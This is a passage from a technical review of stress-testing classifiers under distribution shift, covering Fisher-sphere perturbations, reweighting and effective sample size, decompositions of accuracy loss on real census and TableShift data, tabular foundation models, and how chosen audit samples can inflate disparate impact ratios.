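*Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions and robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* notes that, for small shifts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the squared Fisher distance. Small shifts that are equally large by one measure are therefore nearly equally large by the other. The more important difference is that Gauchy and colleagues consider every distribution in the family at a given Fisher distance, a set they call a Fisher sphere, instead of choosing one shift of that size. They report the largest and smallest perturbed-law index over the sphere.

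For example, suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and a classifier gives label 1 to values above 1. Every altered distribution in the table lies at a Fisher distance of 0.5 from the original.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Higher mean only | 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Wider spread only | 0 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
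| Largest share | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Smallest share | −0.33 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Both extremes combine a change in the mean with a change in spread. Gauchy and colleagues found the same for one input of a standard three-input test function, where changing the mean or the variance alone did not produce the extremes.

The sphere has no simple formula for most families of distributions. Gauchy and colleagues solve differential equations that trace shortest paths outwards from the original distribution, stop each path at the chosen distance, and use the endpoints as a sample of the sphere. They then reweight the existing simulation runs for each endpoint.

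Gauchy and colleagues' main application is the simulated loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor mentioned earlier. The output is the highest temperature of the metal around the fuel, which must stay below a regulatory limit. Seven physical inputs were uncertain, and 1,000 runs were available. They perturbed each input at distances from 0.1 to 0.5, with 100 distributions on each sphere, and recorded the relative change in the 95% quantile of the temperature. Perturbing inputs 3 and 7 could raise this quantile most. Earlier work on the Gaussian scale had not identified this pair, probably because it changed only one parameter of each distribution at a time.

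Gauchy and colleagues stopped increasing the distance once fewer than 10 of the 1,000 outputs lay above the perturbed quantile, to avoid relying on too few runs. The tenth-highest output was about 4% above the original 95% quantile, so that was the largest rise in the quantile they could report. Input 7 came close to this limit. The results therefore rank the inputs but don't rule out a larger rise under a bigger shift. Gauchy and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

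The method assumes that the inputs are independent and that their ranges are known. This is reasonable for some physical constants, but neither assumption is safe for a classifier's features. *Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions* suggests using copulas to allow for dependence, but tests only independent inputs. The analyst also has to choose a family of distributions for each feature, and the worst distribution may lie outside that family.

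### Effective sample size

Reweighting for a large shift can leave too little data to estimate its effect, whatever measure of shift the analyst uses. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares this to an opinion poll, in which each person's vote should carry about the same weight. If a few people carry most of the weight, a poll of a thousand is no better than a much smaller one.

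The effective sample size puts a number on this loss. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of records drawn directly from the new distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of records. When reweighting raises the mean of the five toy records from 3 to 4, the squared weights sum to about 0.31, so the effective sample size is about 3.2 out of 5. In the Adult data, lowering the mean age to 25 put half of the weight on 14% of the records, so the effective sample size is at most 48% of the original.

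The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If a feature follows a standard normal distribution and the analyst raises its mean by $\delta$, the average squared likelihood ratio is $e^{\delta^2}$, and the effective sample size is the number of records divided by $e^{\delta^2}$.

| Rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Variance factor | Effective size of 10,000 records |
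|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.3 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,103 | 1 |

This happens because the records that matter most under the new distribution are rare in the old one. At a shift of three standard deviations, half of the new population lies above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 original records do.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a less demanding requirement in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Under conditions that often hold in large systems, reweighting needs roughly $e^{KL}$ records, where $KL$ is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. A much smaller sample is likely to fail, and a much larger one is enough. For a shift of two standard deviations, $e^{KL}$ is only about 7, while the variance factor is 55. They note that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than necessary.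 But they did not try to find error bounds tight enough for practical use, so $e^{KL}$ is best treated as a bare minimum for a classifier.

Shifting several features at once requires much more data, because the divergences of independent features add. Raising ten independent normal features by one standard deviation each gives a divergence of 5. The minimum is then about 150 records, but the variance factor is about 22,000, which is too large for most of the test sets described here.

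The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is poor. It is calculated only from the records in the dataset, so it ignores rare records that happen to be missing and would have had very large weights. Elvira and colleagues found that it overstated the true precision when they shifted the mean of a normal distribution, and that the error grew with the shift. The exponential feature in the first table is an extreme case. At level 1, the average squared likelihood ratio in the population is infinite, but any dataset would still give an effective sample size of at least 1. The divergence at that level is only 0.90, so a small divergence does not guarantee a precise estimate. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a similar case, with a finite divergence and an infinite average squared error.

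### Intervals for label shares and label changes

Elvira and colleagues also criticise the formula because it does not depend on the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. For example, suppose the toy classifier's dataset has 1,000 records, 200 at each value from 1 to 5, and the analyst again raises the feature's mean to 4. The effective sample size is 645. If the labels were unrelated to the feature and 40% of them were label 1, reweighting would widen the 95% interval for that share from ±0.030 to ±0.038.

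The toy labels, however, depend on the feature, so the effective sample size, which gives a share of 0.72 ± 0.035, overstates the uncertainty. Each sample's weights bring the feature's weighted mean to exactly 4, which removes much of the chance variation in the labels. Allowing for this reduces the uncertainty to ±0.013.

The bootstrap accounts for this without a special formula. The analyst draws 1,000 records from the dataset with replacement, recalculates the weights so that the mean is again 4, and computes the share. The analyst repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Gauchy and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for their index because the theoretical formula for its error contains the quantities they want to estimate. The bootstrap can't supply missing records, so the effective sample size remains useful as a warning.

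Moving records to new values avoids unequal weights. If a proportion $C$ of $n$ records change label, an approximate 95% interval for the label-change rate is

$$C\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}}.$$

In the income test that moved about 9,800 records and changed nearly 10% of their labels, the margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points. If no labels change, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. In that case, a standard upper limit for the share of labels that change is $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 records.

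The standard error of a change in a label's share needs a different formula, because the analyst compares the same records before and after the shift. If the share changes by $\Delta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{(C-\Delta^2)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $C$ is the fraction of them that gain or lose the label. Treating the two sets of labels as independent samples would usually overstate the standard error. None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the moved records are unrealistic.

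Bachoc and colleagues prove a more general result about reweighting. They assume that the records are independent draws from a population whose values are bounded, that the quantity whose average the analyst sets varies smoothly, and that the population can reach the target. The reweighted dataset then approaches the correctly reweighted population, and the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks in proportion to

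$$n^{-1/(p+2)},$$

where $p$ is the number of features. The 2 accounts for the true and predicted labels.

At this rate, halving the distance with the 14 features of the Adult data would take about 65,000 times as many records. But the distance covers the whole joint distribution, and a single label share is much easier to estimate. The error of that estimate normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many records halve it. The theorem confirms that the method converges to the right answer but is of little use for choosing a sample size.

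### Importance rankings can change too

The importance rankings that analysts use for screening also depend on the original distribution. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, search for the change in the joint distribution that alters a total Sobol index most. They divide the input space into boxes, calculate how the index responds to the probability in each box, and raise or lower each probability so that the effects on the index add up. They then recalculate the indices by reweighting the existing runs.

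They set the size of the shift by how precisely its effect can be estimated, accepting a perturbation only if no index's relative standard error rises to more than 1.5 times its original value. This ensures that the data can support the result, but a larger dataset, which allows a larger perturbation, doesn't make a real shift of that size any more likely. The factor of 1.5 is also a judgement, which they describe only as reasonable.

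Hart and Gremaud tried the method on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain parameters. Two were clearly the most influential, though their order was uncertain, and another was unimportant under every perturbation. When the researchers changed the unimportant parameter's distribution from uniform to one with little probability near its upper end, all the indices looked robust. This happened because every box spanned this parameter's full range, so the low probability at one end limited how far the method could change any box. A test can therefore make a model look stable because it allows only tiny shifts.

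In their companion paper on marginal distributions, Hart and Gremaud studied a model of how a contaminant spreads, with nine independent inputs that could each vary by 30% either way. Source strength was the most important input under the original distributions but fell to fifth under one set of perturbed distributions. An analyst who had kept only the top few inputs might have missed those that overtook it.

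The two papers also show that a wider class of shifts doesn't always reveal more. For a sum of ten inputs, changing the marginal distributions separately moved the indices more than changing the joint distribution, even though the joint approach can also introduce dependence between inputs. Dividing one input's range at a time allowed much finer changes with the same number of runs.

### Setting a pass threshold

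A pass mark must specify the size of the shift and the largest acceptable effect. Past drift is the most direct evidence for how large the shift should be. Suppose the mean age of a lender's applicants has never changed by more than 0.8 years from one year to the next, and the lender plans to use its classifier for three years. A shift of 2.4 years then covers three such changes in the same direction. Part of the recorded drift will be sampling noise, which the lender can estimate by shuffling the records between two years and measuring the difference again. Past drift is a poor guide if something new is about to happen, such as an advertising campaign aimed at pensioners.

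When there is no useful history, domain knowledge can set the size of the shift. A hospital, for example, can use the manufacturer's tolerance for its scanner. For uncertain physical inputs, *Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions* suggests extending the test to the least informative plausible distribution, such as a uniform one, or to the most harmful plausible one. It also considers working backwards from an unacceptable output, as the smallest-shift tests do. Some families of distributions limit how large the shift can be. For example, a triangular distribution whose peak starts in the middle of its range can move by a Fisher distance of at most $\pi/2$, which takes the peak to one end. But this limit comes from the choice of a triangular distribution, so it gives no information about the physical system.

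The acceptable effect should depend on how much harm a wrong label does. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year, a wrong decision costs it $400 on average, and replacing the classifier would cost $80,000. Replacement would pay for itself within a year if it prevented 200 errors, or 2% of decisions, so the lender could set the limit at a two-percentage-point rise in the error rate. If bad loans cost much more than wrongly rejected applicants, the lender should count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by its cost.

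When the true labels are unknown but the shift can't have changed them, a label-change rate below 2% is enough to pass, because the error rate can't rise by more than the share of predicted labels that change.

The lender should compare its limit with the upper end of the interval. If the estimated rise is 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.3, the classifier hasn't been shown to meet a limit of 2 points. The true rise could still be below that limit, so the lender needs more records, preferably ones that resemble the shifted population.

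## Whether the tests predict behaviour under real shifts

Suppose a lender lowers every income in its records by 10%, and its classifier changes only 1% of its decisions. The decisions are stable under this change, but they could still be wrong if incomes really fell, because people with lower incomes may also be less likely to repay. A shift can change a record's true label, its predicted label, both or neither. The table describes these four cases for records that the classifier labelled correctly before the shift.

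| | True label stays the same | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label stays the same | Still right: a brightened shirt still gets the label "shirt" | Now wrong: the lender accepts someone who can no longer repay |
| Predicted label changes | Now wrong: rounding an income turns a good applicant's acceptance into a rejection | Still right: the lender rejects someone who can no longer repay |

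When there are only two labels, a record switches between right and wrong exactly when either its predicted label or its true label changes, but not both. This holds whether the classifier was right or wrong before the shift. Suppose a shift changes 10% of predicted labels, so the label-change rate is 10%, and also changes 10% of true labels. If the changes affect the same records, the error rate stays the same. If they affect different records, 20% of records switch between right and wrong.

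A classifier that accepts everyone passes every test of label stability, including adversarial ones, because its labels never change. A classifier that ignores a relevant feature has a less obvious version of the same fault. Suppose 5% of employed borrowers and 30% of unemployed borrowers default, and a lender's classifier doesn't use employment. If unemployment among its borrowers rises from 5% to 15% and nothing else changes, the default rate rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. A test that changes employment in the records would find no changed labels, so the classifier would look perfectly robust. A better classifier would reject some of the newly unemployed borrowers and therefore look less stable.

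The lender could detect this fault by reweighting the old records and checking the error rate, because each borrower keeps their true label. The share of accepted applicants would not reveal it.

### What altered features cannot show

Even the error rate covers only part of what can go wrong. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of a record with feature values $x$ before and after a real shift, and let $e_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $e_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the classifier's error rates on such records. The total change in the error rate is

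$$\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,e_{\text{old}}(x)+\sum_x q(x)\,\big(e_{\text{new}}(x)-e_{\text{old}}(x)\big).$$

Reweighting estimates the first sum but not the second, because the second comes from a change in the relation between the features and the true label, and the old records contain no information about that change.

For example, suppose a classifier errs on 10% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older ones, and the share of older applicants rises from 50% to 70%. If nothing else changes, reweighting the test data by age correctly predicts that the overall error rate will rise from 15% to 17%. If a recession also raises the error rate among older applicants to 35%, the overall rate rises to 27.5%. The shift in age accounts for 2 points of that increase, and the higher error rate among older applicants accounts for the other 10.5. Testing a larger shift in age would not have predicted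 this result, because reweighting by age cannot raise the overall error rate above 20%.

New data without true labels may not show how well a classifier performs under a real shift. If the relation between the features and the true labels changes but the distribution of the features does not, a fixed classifier produces the same mix of labels and scores as before, so a monitor that uses only features and predictions cannot detect the change. A study written by AI agents reached the same conclusion, according to a reviewer's summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

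The relation between the features and the label often changes because of something the data don't record. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in different states because of local wages, which may not be among the features. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables and hidden confounders as the reason such changes are common in tabular data. They are rarer in images, where people mostly agree on what a picture shows.

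### How much accuracy real shifts cost

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on US census and traffic data from a different place or year than their training data, and estimated how much accuracy the classifiers lost to each cause.

Real data pose a problem that the formula hides. Nobody can estimate the new error rate for kinds of record that don't occur in the new place. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the two relations on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to records that are common in both places:

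$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

To find the weights, they train a second classifier to predict which place a record came from. The change in error then splits into three steps:

1. Go from the old feature distribution to the shared one, keeping the old relation.
2. Keep the shared distribution, but switch to the new relation.
3. Go from the shared distribution to the new feature distribution, keeping the new relation.

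Step 2 gives the loss from the changed relation, and steps 1 and 3 together give the loss from changed features. The table shows the results for XGBoost. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, is roughly the most that a perfect forecast of the new features could have revealed.

| Task | Shift | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to changed relation | Points due to changed features |
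|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 |

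Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by drawing 80% of the training records from people aged 25 or under and reversing the proportions in the test records. The method correctly attributes none of the resulting loss in performance to a changed relation between the features and the label. The loss is as large as the one from moving a classifier from California to Puerto Rico, so a change in a single feature's distribution can be serious.

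Among 169 pairs of populations with losses of more than 8 points, the changed relation between features and labels caused most of the loss in at least 80% of cases (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). Artificial shifts may therefore be a poor guide to how a classifier will do in a new state or country. This is less clearly a problem for a lender that stays in one market, because changed features caused nearly all of the loss in the one comparison over time. One comparison is weak evidence, though, and *TabDivER* (2026) reports that in industrial datasets split by date, similar records can carry different labels as relations change.

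The Adult income data, which many of the tests described earlier use, may make those tests look better than they are. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the largest group in the data, white men, and applied it to the smallest, non-white women. Its error rate was close to the lowest that a classifier of that type could achieve for non-white women, which suggests that the relation between the features and income is much the same in both groups. If so, good results on these data are weak evidence that a stress test works when that relation changes.

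*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (last revised in August 2025), an extended version of the 2023 study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, supports the main finding. Across 8 datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, the most common kind of shift was still a change in the relation between the features and the label. Training methods designed to withstand a worst-case shift did no better than ordinary ones, and performance depended more on the type of model and its settings than on the kind or size of shift the methods guarded against.

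Liu and colleagues also show how an analyst can use some true labels from the new population. They trained one income model on Californian records and another on Puerto Rican records, both weighted to the shared distribution, and compared their predictions for the same people. The predictions differed especially for college graduates in business and education jobs. An artificial shift in education would change the number of these graduates in the data but would not show what they earn in Puerto Rico.

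### Why a small loss can be a bad sign

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 classification tasks, each with a real difference between the training and test populations, such as patients with different types of insurance. The best tuned tree-based classifiers lost between 1.25 and 34.5 points of accuracy. These figures don't show how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss.

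They also compared 19 training methods. Some of the methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy under the shift than ordinary ones, but mainly because they were less accurate before it. A lender that chose a classifier only by how little accuracy it lost could end up with a less accurate one.

In an exploratory analysis from the same study, the change in a classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the change in the features' distribution. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to the change in the features, but had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the share of each true label. If this holds more widely, counting changed labels mostly measures how far the features' distribution has moved.

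Gardner and colleagues suggest that changed features may explain most of the remaining loss, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating a change in the share of each true label as a separate cause. Those shares can change because the features change, because the relation between features and labels changes, or both, so accounting for them removes some of the effect of both causes. The three-step comparison separates the two causes more directly, but its results depend on the choice of shared distribution.

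The two studies also differ on whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two across all tasks and methods, though some of this must arise because certain tasks are easier than others in both populations. Liu and colleagues compared many classifiers on one shift at a time. A linear fit to accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after the artificial age shift, but only 4% after the move from California to Oregon. A classifier's ordinary test score can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy after a real shift.

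Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, studied the effect of losing features, as happens when sensors break. In 12 datasets, they removed some of the features after training and replaced each missing value with the feature's average or most common category. This artificial test closely imitates a system that fills gaps in the same way. The more strongly the missing features were correlated with the outcome, the more performance fell, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

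Their results also include a stable but inaccurate model. The table compares CatBoost, which uses decision trees, with a neural network called NODE on tasks with two labels. Accuracy losses are relative to each model's original accuracy, and ranks are by average accuracy among 24 models.

| Features missing | CatBoost's loss | CatBoost's rank | NODE's loss | NODE's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 22 |
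| 20% | 3.5% | 1 | 0.9% | 23 |
| 40% | 10.5% | 4 | 3.1% | 20 |
| 80% | 23.8% | 5 | 10.9% | 14 |
| All | 33.2% | 8 | 17.9% | 7 |

NODE always loses much less accuracy than CatBoost, but it ranks above CatBoost only when every feature is missing. In that case, neither model has any information about the record.

### Tabular foundation models

Some newer classifiers, called tabular foundation models, are neural networks that have already trained on a very large number of datasets, often artificial ones. The user gives the network labelled records as examples, and it labels new records without further training. In a robustness test, the fixed classifier is therefore the network together with its examples.

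Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks, although two of the models were too demanding to run on the largest task. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive record higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The paper says every model did worse after the shift but also reports slight improvements for a few, so the safest conclusion is that most did worse.

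These losses in area under the curve look small beside the 22.6 points of accuracy that the best tree-based classifier lost on one of the same tasks, predicting whether people repay a home equity loan. However, the results come from different models and use different measures. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a small loss on it doesn't show that the predicted labels are still accurate. If most applicants in the new population are bad risks, a model can still rank them correctly while its old threshold accepts far too many.

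*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three foundation models with eight other types of model on 142 datasets, using test records that match how people would apply the models. For example, a bank that wants to stop fraud in new transactions needs test records from after the training period, while one investigating past transactions can test on a random sample of them. The foundation models were competitive when the test records came from a later period and there were at most 100,000 training records. They did worse than older methods when the test records came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The benchmark ranks models, so it doesn't show how much worse any one of them would perform after a shift.

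In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) used artificial shifts to look for label changes that must be errors. They predicted diseases from the proportions of microbes in people's guts. They changed only the less informative species, so the true labels should have stayed the same. In one test they removed common species, in another they turned small values into zeros, and in a third they replaced zeros with values that other people had. All three changes made the models less accurate, and replacing zeros reduced accuracy the most. Extra zeros affected the foundation models more than they affected a random forest.

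The design doesn't fully isolate the uninformative species. The proportions must sum to 1, so Perciballi and colleagues rescaled each record after changing it, which also altered the values of the protected species. They chose the protected species by removing them one at a time until a random forest's performance fell by 3 points. After such a small drop, the unprotected species could still have contained much of the information. The models may therefore have been responding partly to changes in informative species.

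### Checking a forecast against later data

Yu and colleagues group evaluation methods by whether labelled records, unlabelled records or no records are available from after the shift. Artificial shifts are for cases with no records from after the shift. Once new records arrive, an analyst can check the forecast made with the artificial shifts.

Namkoong and colleagues checked this in their study of doctor visits. Of the three classifiers, only the one they had scored as least stable got substantially worse. This is encouraging, but it is only one success with a small number of classifiers.

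A lender can run a similar check on its own history. If it has kept a classifier from 2022, it can reweight its 2022 records to match the average age of the 2025 applicants, forecast the acceptance rate and the error rate, and compare both with the actual 2025 rates. If the forecast acceptance rate is wrong by more than chance would explain, the reweighted features did not match those of the real applicants, perhaps because incomes changed as well as ages. If the acceptance forecast is right but the error forecast is wrong, the relation between features and labels has probably changed. The lender can measure errors only among applicants whose true labels it eventually learns, which usually excludes those it rejected.

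True labels can take years to arrive, so some researchers look for warning signs without them. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for tabular foundation models that is meant to ignore harmless shifts. It uses a small set of old records with known labels. When a new batch arrives, the monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to label the old records correctly while changing the network's labels for the new batch. If the new records resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the loss on the old records stays high. If the new records are very different, the network can do both and the loss falls.

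The monitor raises an alarm if this loss is lower than in nearly all of $K$ trial runs on batches of old data. For a chosen level $\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{K+1},$$

or 6% for a level of 5% and 99 trial runs. Across 14 datasets, the monitor did at least as well as 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts, and it offered the best trade-off when the shifts were harmless.

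The guarantee doesn't cover those results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose one of the settings using data they already knew to be shifted. They also prove that the monitor's signal appears under extreme shifts, but the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. Like any method that has no new true labels, the monitor cannot detect a change in how labels relate to features if the features look the same as before.

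### Using altered data in an audit

Changing the data can also make a classifier look fairer than it is. In the US, auditors often calculate a disparate impact ratio, which is the share of positive labels in the less favoured group divided by the share in the other group. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and 0.8 is a common minimum.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes calculated this ratio for women and men in the Adult data while adding the same amount to everyone's capital gain, regardless of gender. The ratio improved as the average gain rose, although the classifier stayed the same. This can happen when both groups' shares of positive labels rise by the same amount. If a classifier gives a positive label to 10% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.33. If a shift adds 20 percentage points to both shares,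 making them 30% and 50%, the ratio rises to 0.60, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, asked whether a dishonest organisation could exploit this. In their scenario, the organisation supplies the records for its own audit, and a regulator uses statistical tests to check whether they are representative of the full dataset. The table shows the highest ratio among audit samples that passed all seven tests, for samples with 10% or 20% as many records as the full dataset.

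| Dataset | Ratio in full data | Highest with 10% sample | Highest with 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health insurance | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Census income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

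Three of the seven classifiers could falsely appear to meet the 0.8 minimum at both sample sizes. Two of these were already fairly close to it. The third used bank fraud data, in which only about 1% of records are positive, so changing a few of them has a large effect on the ratio. Doubling the sample made deception harder in every dataset, because smaller differences from the full data became detectable.

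Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use large samples, combine several tests of representativeness, and avoid letting the organisation choose the records. Where possible, auditors should also have access to the full dataset or be able to request more of it.

Lafargue and colleagues summarise Article 9 of the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate risks and reduce them to an acceptable level before deployment. A provider might offer a robustness test as part of its evidence. It would have even more freedom than in a fairness audit, because it could choose not only the records but also the features, the direction and size of each shift, and the measure of the effect. An auditor can limit this freedom by setting these choices before seeing any results, and by asking for error rates on recent labelled records alongside the artificial shifts.
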